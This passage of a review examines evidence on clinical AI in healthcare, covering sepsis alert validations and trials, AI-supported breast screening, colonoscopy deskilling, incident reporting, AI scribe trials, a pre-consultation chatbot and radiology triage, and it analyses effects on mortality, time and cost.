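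The commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, so even a correct alert had little chance of changing a patient's care. None of these validations measured whether patients came to harm.

### Better predictions, but still many alerts

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

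| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Discrimination | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the first at every site. The first version's discrimination ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at the same 60% sensitivity, between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

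The differences between hospitals matter as much as the improvement. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but a larger share of its alerts were correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. A threshold chosen at one hospital could also be badly wrong for another. Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch 60% of cases, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would have produced many more alerts there.

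The last row of the table makes the 60% look better than it is. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases, and the model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of the total. The excluded patients may have needed an alert less than most, because many were probably visibly ill on arrival.

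Even the improved model would create a lot of work. It rescores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would check 21 to 35 alerts to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues point out that it would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

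Sepsis tools often produce many alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites positive predictive values from 5.8% to 54% for alerts in emergency departments. A low value can be tolerable if alerts are quick to check, but a hospital that gives antibiotics after every alert would expose many patients to side effects for no benefit.

All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before launch, so the results may be better than a hospital would get without adjusting it. Wong and colleagues could not test this because no site used the unadjusted version. They also measured the model's accuracy, not its effect on deaths. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still had the original. AI committees at those organisations now have a strong reason to ask why they still have it.

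### Prompt responses and lower mortality

The best-known evidence that a sepsis alert might save lives concerns the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) includes it among nine studies of AI that advised clinicians, eight during live care and one on written test cases.

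TREWS, a sepsis alert system, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and prompted a clinician to confirm each alert. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Both figures are adjusted for differences in how patients presented and how ill they were.

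Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly may have differed from the rest in other ways, because the hospitals did not randomly choose which alerts clinicians would confirm promptly. Suppose an alert identifies 2,000 patients with sepsis. Half have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of dying, and the other half have a confusing illness and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of alerts for the obvious cases and 40% for the confusing ones. Even if prompt confirmation saves nobody, mortality will be 13.3% among patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly and 17.5% among the rest.

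Adjusting for severity helps only if the records capture the relevant differences. They may not show how clear the diagnosis was, or whether the ward had enough staff that night to do everything faster. The bias could also hide some of the benefit, because doctors may respond fastest to the patients who look sickest. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias for reasons like these.

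Every patient in the comparison was at a hospital with TREWS. The study therefore suggests that responding quickly to an alert may help, but it doesn't show that installing TREWS reduces deaths. The October commentary credits much of the system's success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it. They may well have improved it, but no hospital used a version designed without them for comparison.

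### COMPOSER, before and after

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared care with and without a sepsis alert. In December 2022, the University of California San Diego introduced the COMPOSER model at its two emergency departments. The model makes no prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training data. If it predicts sepsis, a nurse sees a warning with the main reasons for the prediction and can message a doctor from the same screen.

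The alert placed little burden on individual nurses. Earlier tests suggested that only about 20% of its warnings would be correct, a rate similar to that of Epic's second version, but each nurse saw an average of 1.65 warnings a month. After a nurse responded, the software did not repeat the warning for 8 to 12 hours. Nurses closed only 5.9% of the warnings without choosing a response, and in more than half of cases they said they would notify a doctor immediately. A tool's alert burden therefore depends on how many alerts each person receives as well as on its positive predictive value.

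Researchers studying a sepsis alert compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before its launch with 1,152 in the five months after it. They estimated that the alert lowered in-hospital mortality by 1.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), equivalent to 22 fewer deaths. Compliance with the hospital's standard set of sepsis treatments and tests rose by 5 percentage points, to 53%.

Observed mortality fell only from 10.3% to 9.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The estimated benefit depends heavily on a statistical model's prediction that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. A rise was plausible, since most of the five months fell in winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse.

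The published figures imply that the number of patients with sepsis rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day after the alert was launched, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. To count as having sepsis, a patient needed a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. If the alert prompted doctors to test and treat more people with mild infections, it could have lowered the mortality rate by adding low-risk patients to the count, without preventing any deaths. However, patients' severity scores were similar in both periods, which is evidence against this explanation, and winter may account for the extra cases.

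The estimate also implies that the alert was remarkably effective. COMPOSER produced about 1,100 warnings in the five months. If 20% were correct, about 225 were for patients with sepsis, and preventing 22 deaths would mean saving one in ten of those patients. More than 20% of the warnings may have been correct, or, as Boussina and colleagues speculate, the launch may have made staff watch for sepsis more closely even without a warning. The fall in mortality was statistically significant at one hospital but not at the other.

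The university's oversight was unusually thorough. Before the launch, doctors reviewed the model's silent predictions and the team adjusted the model. Nurses received training and regular feedback. Afterwards, the team checked the model's accuracy every two weeks and monitored the data it received, with preset limits that would trigger retraining. The university introduced the alert and this oversight together, so the study cannot show whether the same software would have done worse without the oversight.

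### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Randomisation removes much of the uncertainty about who responded and what else changed. In a Thai emergency department, researchers randomly assigned shifts to a machine-learning alert on a shared screen or to a conventional fixed-rule alert. Taj and colleagues report results for the 574 patients with sepsis.

| | Machine-learning alert | Conventional alert |
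|---|---|---|
| Patients | 256 | 318 |
| Antibiotics within one hour | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| Antibiotics within three hours | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Median time to antibiotics | 46 minutes | 50 minutes |

These are modest improvements in care that was already fast. The trial tested whether a machine-learning alert was better than one based on simple rules, so it does not show how much either helped compared with no alert. Its main outcome was the timing of antibiotics, and with 574 patients it was probably too small to detect a realistic difference in deaths.

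The improvements may also be less certain than they look. Patients on the same shift share doctors and a crowded waiting room, so their results are not independent. A simple calculation that treats them as independent gives almost exactly the published P values, which suggests that the trial's analysis may have done the same. The trial compared two kinds of alert in one department and did not vary the hospital's oversight of either.

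An American trial of 598 patients with sepsis in one emergency department had more encouraging results with a model that had performed poorly elsewhere. In the intervention group, software flagged the risk to the doctor and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and patients spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days, compared with 22.5). Boussina and colleagues identify the software as Epic's sepsis score, and the trial predates its second version.

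This is consistent with the Michigan results, because a model that misses most cases can still help some patients if a pharmacist acts on the ones it finds. The pharmacist may have contributed more than the prediction did, but the trial could not test this because it had no group in which a pharmacist received messages based on something simpler.

Pooled research does not settle the question either. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies published by December 2021 and estimated that alerts cut mortality by 29%, and by 44% when they used machine learning. Thirty of the 36 studies were not randomised, and 44% is more than twice the relative reduction reported for either TREWS or COMPOSER. The estimate probably includes the effects of other improvements hospitals made when they introduced their alerts.

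### Did anyone count deaths in a larger trial?

The strongest evidence that an AI warning can reduce deaths comes from a Taiwanese trial published in 2024 and described by Taj and colleagues. Software read patients' electrocardiograms and warned the responsible doctor when a patient seemed likely to die soon. Researchers randomly assigned 15,965 patients, under the care of 39 doctors, to this service or usual care. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients with the service died, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients.

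Most of the benefit was among patients whose tracings the software had classed as high risk (hazard ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90). A benefit should appear there if the warnings work, since the software gave doctors no warning about the other patients. Taj and colleagues treat the result cautiously because of this pattern, but a better reason for caution is that this is one trial in one country. Its result may depend on what the doctors could offer a patient after a warning, such as a bed with closer monitoring.

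A second Taiwanese trial, published in 2025, tested software for detecting a weakly pumping heart. Among 13,631 hospital patients, doctors with the software found more cases (1.5% versus 1.1%), but 30-day mortality was almost the same in both groups. A month may be too short for heart treatment to show its full effect. The researchers changed the main outcome from the one they had registered, and Taj and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

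An earlier American study, which was not randomised, used the staggered launch of a deterioration alert at 19 hospitals in one health system. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the alert's scores and called the hospital's emergency team when they were worried. Patients who reached the alert threshold were less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals where the service was running than at those still waiting for it (relative risk 0.84, confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

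Comparing hospitals over the same years is more convincing than comparing one hospital before and after it launches the alert. However, the first hospitals to launch it may have had better computers or stronger emergency teams. The remote nurses are an organisational safeguard because they stop many false alarms from reaching the ward. Every hospital with the alert had these nurses, so the study measured the combined effect of both.

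### Breast screening with a fixed protocol

Hospitals usually let clinicians decide what to do with an alert, but in Sweden's MASAI trial, a protocol specified how AI would be used in breast screening. The software gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The radiologists also saw the software's findings. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

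Sánchez reports results for 105,934 women. Interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, are an important check on the AI because some are tumours that the radiologists missed.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
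| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' screen-reading workload fell by 44%, nearly all of it because the AI protocol sent most examinations to one radiologist instead of two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist. For every 1,000 women, standard reading takes 2,000 readings, while the AI protocol takes 1,100 (900 for the single-read examinations and 200 for the others), a reduction of 45%. This calculation counts readings, not minutes, so a radiologist who spent longer on each image would save less than 45% of their reading time.

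The trial also tested whether this saving led to more missed cancers, and it met its target for showing that AI was not meaningfully worse. The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be a fall of about a third or a rise of nearly a fifth. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75, compared with 89) or larger than 2 cm (38, compared with 48). These differences are reassuring, although the trial was not designed to test them.

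It is still uncertain whether AI-supported breast screening makes women healthier. It found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Most of the extra cancers therefore would not have appeared before the next screening. Some would have grown and become harder to treat, while others might never have caused trouble. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks the extra cancers point to a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is a good sign, but as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

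MASAI also gives context for the laboratory experiments on automation bias. With the software and protocol used in the trial, any errors caused by wrong AI suggestions did not outweigh the cancers that AI helped to find.

Two studies of routine screening found higher cancer detection rates with AI. In Denmark, cancers found per 1,000 screenings rose from 7.0 to 8.2 after AI was introduced, according to a review of over-detection. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain some of the increase.

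Other trials used AI in different ways. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of three such trials but advises readers not to use the average, because the trials addressed different questions. A hospital that wants MASAI's results would have to copy that trial's reading rules as well as buy similar software.

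The protocol is the clearest example here of an organisation controlling how clinicians use AI. But all the women in the AI group were screened using both the software and the protocol, so the trial shows that the combination worked, but not what would have happened if each radiologist had decided when a second reading was necessary.

### What happens when the AI is switched off?

An AI tool can improve care while clinicians use it but leave them less able to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Doctors look especially for adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of patients in whom they find at least one.

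A Polish study published in 2025 compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The adenoma detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Sánchez. This fall would matter to patients if it were real and lasting, because a lower detection rate is associated with a higher risk of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy.

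The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients may have differed between the periods. Once a clinic has AI, for example, staff might use it for the patients most likely to have polyps, leaving fewer polyps to find in those examined without it. Doctors may also have been busier in the second period. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a signal that needs testing, not a demonstrated effect.

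Even if AI caused the fall in polyp detection, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to seeing polyps marked on the screen might search less carefully when the marks are missing, but return to normal within a week. Lost skill would take longer to recover. Researchers could distinguish the two by following doctors through several weeks without AI, or by testing them on recorded examinations after telling them that no marks will appear.

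The effect on patients also depends on how often the AI is unavailable. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If detection rose by 9 points with AI and fell by 6 points when doctors worked without it, patients overall would still benefit as long as doctors used AI in more than 40% of examinations. That calculation combines results from different countries and may be too optimistic. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which describes a later Norwegian trial, notes that studies of routine care have cast doubt on whether AI raises detection at all. If it doesn't, any loss of skill would leave patients worse off overall.

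The Norwegian researchers describe the evidence on both learning and deskilling as scarce. They chose a prospective design and included doctors with different levels of experience, which should help to separate learning among beginners from deskilling among experts. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure is convenient because Norway's national registry already uses it, but it would miss any change limited to smaller polyps. In one of the two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, adenomas of 5 mm or less accounted for much of AI's benefit.

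A clinic could check for this problem by switching off the AI for a random sample of examinations and tracking each doctor's detection rate. The Polish comparison measured something similar, but it did not test whether regular checks would prevent a decline.

### Why incident reports miss most harm

Regulators and hospitals also collect reports of individual incidents. In the United States, the FDA's public database, MAUDE, contains reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may involve medical devices. Manufacturers must report such events, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. The database includes devices that use AI, but manufacturers and hospitals do not have these duties for decision support that the law does not treat as a device.

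Incident reports are most useful for showing how something went wrong. Penda's review of an infant's death, for example, found that the software's records did not show whether the clinician had seen the red alerts. One good report can lead a hospital to fix a fault that average accuracy would not reveal. But a report does not prove that the tool caused the harm, and a database of reports cannot give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many patients the tool was used on.

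Incident reports are likely to severely undercount problems with AI. The first Epic model gave no alert in 1,709 stays with sepsis at Michigan, and the researchers found these only by checking the records of every stay. A doctor who never sees an alert has no particular reason to think about the software. To report one of these misses, someone would have had to notice that treatment was late, know that the software should have raised an alert, think that an alert would have made a difference, and take the time to file a report.

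Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that missed alerts harm 100 patients. If staff recognise a delay in 50 cases, connect 10 of those to the software and report five, the database will contain reports of only five of the 100 cases. Harm from false alarms may be even harder to trace. If an alert leads to unnecessary antibiotics and the patient develops a bowel infection two weeks later, the doctor treating the infection may not know about the alert.

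Better oversight can increase the number of incident reports even as fewer patients are harmed. For example, if a hospital trains its staff to recognise AI errors and gives them a simple reporting form, reports might rise from 5 to 30 while the number of patients harmed falls from 100 to 60. Anyone who judged the hospital only by its incident reports would wrongly conclude that it had become six times as dangerous.

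## Does AI save time and money in clinical work?

Clinicians spend time checking AI-drafted notes, dismissing false alarms and reporting AI errors, so a tool can speed up one task and slow down another. Judging whether AI makes a clinic more efficient requires measuring the clinician's time per patient, waiting times for patients or results, the number of patients the clinic handles, and the total cost, including checking and oversight.

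AI can save time without saving money. If an AI scribe saves each doctor 15 minutes a day and the doctors go home earlier, the clinic sees no more patients, pays the same salaries and has a new software bill. The scribe may still be worth the money if fewer doctors burn out and resign.

### Trials of note-writing assistants

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month trial at UCLA Health in Los Angeles. Physicians were randomly assigned to use one of two scribes or to keep writing notes in their usual way. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial at UW Health in Wisconsin. Every clinician eventually received the scribe, but they were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13, so those still waiting served as the comparison group.

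| | UCLA | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 physicians | 48 physicians, 18 other practitioners |
| Product | DAX Copilot or Nabla | Abridge |
| Use | DAX 33.5% of visits, Nabla 29.5% | Median 71% of notes |
| Time on notes | DAX no clear change, Nabla 9.5% less | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day |
| Burnout scores | About 7% better | About 20% better |

The time savings in the UCLA trial were small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users spent an average of 41 seconds less on each note than before, but physicians without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster. The saving attributable to Nabla is therefore about 23 seconds a note, or less than eight minutes over 20 visits. The trial does not establish that Nabla is better than DAX, because their confidence intervals overlap widely (a reduction of 1.8% to 17.2%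 for Nabla, and from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase for DAX).

Wisconsin's 20-minute saving is more impressive (confidence interval 15 to 26), but its clinicians had to be willing to use the scribe and complete the training before they could join. The evidence that they also worked less in the evenings is weaker. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that work outside working hours fell by an average of 30 minutes. When Afshar and Baumann left out the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes, with a confidence interval that reached zero. They attribute the extreme values to converting everyone's hours to a standard eight-hour day. With that conversion, a clinician who saw patients for one hour and then spent 30 minutes on notes at home would count as having done four hours of extra work.

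Clinicians in both trials rated their own burnout and knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement may reflect pleasure at getting one. It is even harder to interpret studies without a comparison group, such as *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with the software.

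### Feeling faster

Clinicians' own estimates are a poor measure of the time AI saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% of whom thought they were spending less time on documentation. Their perceived savings had no overall association with the changes in their logs. Clinicians in Hawaii reported saving hours a week, but the logs in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or just over an hour in a five-day week.

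The clinicians may be right that they feel better, because correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing from memory, even if it takes almost as long. The UCLA physicians reported a lower task load. But a hospital that used the clinicians' estimates of time saved to decide how many extra appointments to offer would overbook its clinics.

Simulations can overstate how much time AI saves. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut the share of simulated primary care visits spent on documentation from 36.3% to 11.2%, but the visits were not significantly shorter. Scribes save less time in routine care, partly because clinicians leave them off for many patients.

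### Use and checking

About 15% of the UCLA physicians who received a scribe never used it. If Nabla had no effect on visits where it was off, an average saving of 23 seconds works out to about 78 seconds for each visit where it was on. Using it for every patient might save less per visit, because physicians probably chose the visits that suited it best.

A larger study, published in *JAMA* in April 2026, also links time savings to how often clinicians use scribes. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five American academic institutions with about 6,770 who did not. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. The reduction was three times as large among clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits,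 but only 32% did so, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*.

In the study of 252 physicians, each additional 10 percentage points of scribe use was associated with about 30 seconds less documentation time per scheduled hour. Over eight scheduled hours, that would be 12 minutes less at 30% use and 28 minutes less at 70%. The Wisconsin result, 20 minutes at 71% use, is roughly similar. However, physicians who find that a scribe saves them time have good reason to use it more, so requiring reluctant colleagues to use one might save much less.

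Checking matters as much as use. Suppose a scribe saves three minutes of writing a visit, the clinician spends one minute checking the draft, and 40% of visits use it. The average saving across all visits is:

Share of visits × (minutes saved − minutes checking) = 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.8 minutes

Over 20 visits a day, each clinician gains 16 minutes. The organisation's oversight could change either part of the calculation.

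| | Visits using the scribe | Checking time | Average saving per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 1 minute | 0.8 minutes |
| More checking | 40% | 2 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| More use | 70% | 1 minute | 1.4 minutes |
| More checking and more use | 70% | 2 minutes | 0.7 minutes |

A hospital that required more thorough checks and also persuaded clinicians to use the scribe more would spend about as much time as before, but its notes would be more carefully checked. If checking took longer than three minutes, every additional use would lose time.

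Clinicians need to check the notes that AI scribes draft. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes produced. The failures included invented patient identities and mistakes about allergies and medicines. Two of the scribes documented physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

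The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a hospital might have supplied the right name and date. Without the errors in identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure, and between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes had a verified failure under the different standards the researchers applied. AI models did most of the reviewing, but two clinicians who checked samples of the findings upheld 32 of 33, so the errors were mostly real, though many may have been harmless. UCLA physicians, by comparison, reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns. Omissions are especially hard to catch by reading the draft, because the clinician has to remember what is missing.

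### What oversight costs

Oversight also takes the time of people who never see the patient. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes the work behind the Wisconsin trial. Staff from several disciplines met in working groups, and a live dashboard tracked use and accuracy. Professional coders provided a standard for checking a language model, which then audited diagnosis codes. The team also monitored time in notes, work outside hours and use for drift, because the vendor could change the software without notice.

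This work revealed that the accuracy of diagnosis codes had fallen from 79% to 35% after a change to a note template. Accuracy recovered only after the team redesigned the template and retrained users. A hospital that measured only the time saved could have missed the problem, because a badly coded note can be just as quick to write.

Afshar and Baumann list these tasks but not the staff hours they took, so the net saving is unknown. In the invented clinic, 30 clinicians each see 100 patients a week, so saving an average of 0.8 minutes per patient frees 40 hours a week. If audits, training and monitoring take 10 hours, the clinic still gains 30. A practice with three clinicians would save only four hours, so the same 10 hours of oversight would leave it with a net loss of six. Small practices may therefore need to share this work or buy it from a larger organisation.

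Oversight can also save more time than it takes. If those 10 hours of oversight raised use of the scribe from 40% to 70% in the large clinic, the scribe would free 70 hours instead of 40. An hour of a doctor's time costs more than an hour of an analyst's, so a full account would convert the hours into money.

In a Chinese trial of a chatbot for patients, staff assistance made no difference to the length of consultations, which suggests that some human help may add little. At Penda Health, running the model cost only 4 cents per patient, but that figure excludes the cost of the champions and managers who coached clinicians to use it.

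### Where the saved time goes

In Singapore, observers timed nine clinicians through 169 consultations with and without an AI scribe. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) reports that documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient with the scribe, but consultation length and total time per patient did not change significantly. Clinicians made eye contact with the patient for 77% of the consultation with the scribe, compared with 70% without it. Most of the benefit seems to have been more attention for patients, which a count of appointments would not measure.

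The five American institutions recorded a small increase in appointments, about half a visit per clinician a week, and no change in after-hours work. For a clinician with 32 scheduled hours, the documentation saving would be about 64 minutes a week. Half a visit might use 10 or 15 of those minutes. Clinicians may have spent the rest on longer conversations with patients, other tasks or short breaks during the day, but the logs don't show which.

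### A chatbot before the consultation

AI could save more time by doing part of the consultation in advance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. PreA asked about symptoms and medical history, then wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients of 111 specialists to use PreA alone, use it with a medical assistant's help, or go straight to the specialist.

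| Average minutes | Chatbot alone | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.51 | None |
| Specialist's time reading the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with the chatbot. After subtracting the extra reading time, the specialist saved about 1.1 minutes per patient. Patients spent longer in total, but they could answer the chatbot's questions while waiting. They also rated communication as easier, although they knew which group they were in.

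Specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it, and waiting times were almost the same. This comparison was not randomised, and the chatbot probably cannot explain the whole difference. On average, about 12 of each specialist's patients used it, saving 1.1 minutes each. Even if all 12 came on one shift, the 13 minutes saved would be enough for only three more patients, and the observed difference was nearly four. Busier specialists may have been more likely to take part.

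Tao and colleagues also tested whether doctors were copying the AI. They trained a program to identify which patients had used the chatbot from their notes, and it did about as well as chance. The two groups' notes also contained similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

The result is not fully reassuring, because doctors could have adopted the report's diagnosis. They saw the report only on the patient's phone, which the researchers arranged to prevent copying, so they could not paste its text into their notes. But if a doctor writes "gastritis" instead of "ulcer" because of the report, the note will look like any other, and a program that compares the two groups' notes as a whole could easily miss the change.

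Many notes were also blank. Where doctors recorded a diagnosis, it matched the chatbot's report at least 92% of the time, which could mean that the chatbot was accurate or that doctors followed it. To tell which, the researchers could have had patients in the comparison group use the chatbot too, but hidden the report from the doctor. The simulated Spanish consultations used a similar design, and doctors often matched the AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

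The saving may not carry over to other countries. A minute is a quarter of a four-minute consultation, but a doctor with 20 minutes might use the report to ask better questions and take just as long.

### Moving a scan up the queue

Radiology triage software is meant to shorten turnaround, the time from scan to report, for urgent cases. It moves those cases up the reading queue, so other patients wait longer. Suppose ten scans are waiting, each takes six minutes to read, and the eighth shows a bleed. Without AI, the radiologist finishes that scan after 48 minutes. If the software moves it to the front, its report is ready after six minutes, but the reports for the seven scans that were ahead of it are each ready six minutes later. Those delays total 42 minutes, the same as the time saved on the urgent scan, so the average turnaround does not change.

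That is worthwhile if the flag is right. A false alarm delays the same seven patients without benefit, and frequent flags reduce the benefit even when they are correct. If the software flagged seven of the ten scans, close to the 70% it flagged at the Singapore clinic, the average flagged scan would move up by only one and a half places. A department that reads every scan within minutes has no queue to reorder, so it should expect no effect.

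A department therefore needs to measure turnaround separately for flagged and unflagged scans, starting when the scan ends so that the software's processing time is included. Waiting for the software can also delay reports, as when the Brisbane consultant held back finished reports for hours until its output arrived.

Reducing radiologists' total work requires changing the reading protocol as well as adding software. In MASAI, the 44% saving came from having one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms. Adding software without such a change can increase work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found single studies in which workload rose with image-detection software and with sepsis alerts, though it rates this evidence as very uncertain.

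### Who saves the money?

UW Health in Wisconsin has the clearest financial saving. As it expanded its AI scribe, the number of practitioners using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each practitioner who stopped. Clinics whose doctors type their own notes can't save money this way because they don't pay for human scribes.

Other hospitals gain by earning more. At the five institutions in the *JAMA* study, scribes brought in an extra $167 per clinician a month, which about two additional visits could explain. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports a gain of $1,004 per provider a month at one health system. Extra visits are less likely to explain a sum that large, and higher bills per visit may account for much of it. If a scribe records three health problems where a hurried doctor would have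 noted one, the hospital can justify charging more for the same appointment.

The hospital's gain is then a cost to insurers and, through premiums, to patients. Bruce's article covers a Peterson Health Technology Institute report, which concluded that scribes and billing tools are raising the cost of American healthcare. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) cites an estimate by Blue Cross Blue Shield, an association of insurers, that AI-assisted coding added $942 million through 2025. Insurers and the companies that make the tools have opposing interests in whether AI is blamed, and the companies blame the billing system instead, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

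Some of the extra charges may be for work that doctors had always done but failed to record. In Wisconsin, diagnosis codes matched the documentation better in AI-assisted notes than in notes written by people (6.9 against 5.9 out of 10), so a more detailed note does not necessarily exaggerate. Axios reports that insurers and healthcare providers in the Peterson institute's working group agreed that billing had become more intensive, but that good data for 2025 were still missing. McDill (2026) reports that the first nationwide American study of how scribes affect health spending was only announced in February 2026.

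## What would a long-term study have to measure?

Suppose the imaginary 300-bed hospital starts reviewing its ward alert every month, and a year later fewer of its patients are dying. Because of the reviews, the vendor may have fixed a fault, or nurses may have started responding to alerts they used to ignore. The hospital may also have hired another night doctor. To find out which of these changes reduced deaths, researchers would need to know what the hospital did, how well the alert performed, how much nurses trusted it, how they responded and what happened to patients over the same months.

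*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) separates measures close to the tool's advice, such as whether a clinician acted on an alert, from distant ones, such as deaths. Researchers can link the close measures to the tool more confidently, but patients care more about the distant ones, so a study needs both. Nobody has yet tested the proposed framework, and two of its four authors work for a company that develops diagnostic software.

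The plan below is for the ward alert. The "reviewed sample" is a set of cases in which independent clinicians judge whether the alert was right.

| What to measure | Definition | Source | Timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Planned checks completed, alerts reviewed, complaints answered, days to correct a fault | Committee records and a special log | Monthly | A troublesome tool creates more activity |
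| Tool | Version, threshold, share of alerts correct, share of emergencies flagged | Software logs, patient records, reviewed sample | Monthly | A prevented emergency looks like a false alarm |
| Trust | Willingness to depend on this alert | Short questionnaire | Monthly at first, then less often | Sceptics may leave or stop answering |
| Reliance | Share of correct alerts acted on; share of false alerts rejected | Logs and reviewed sample | Logs continuously, sample quarterly | Reviewers disagree |
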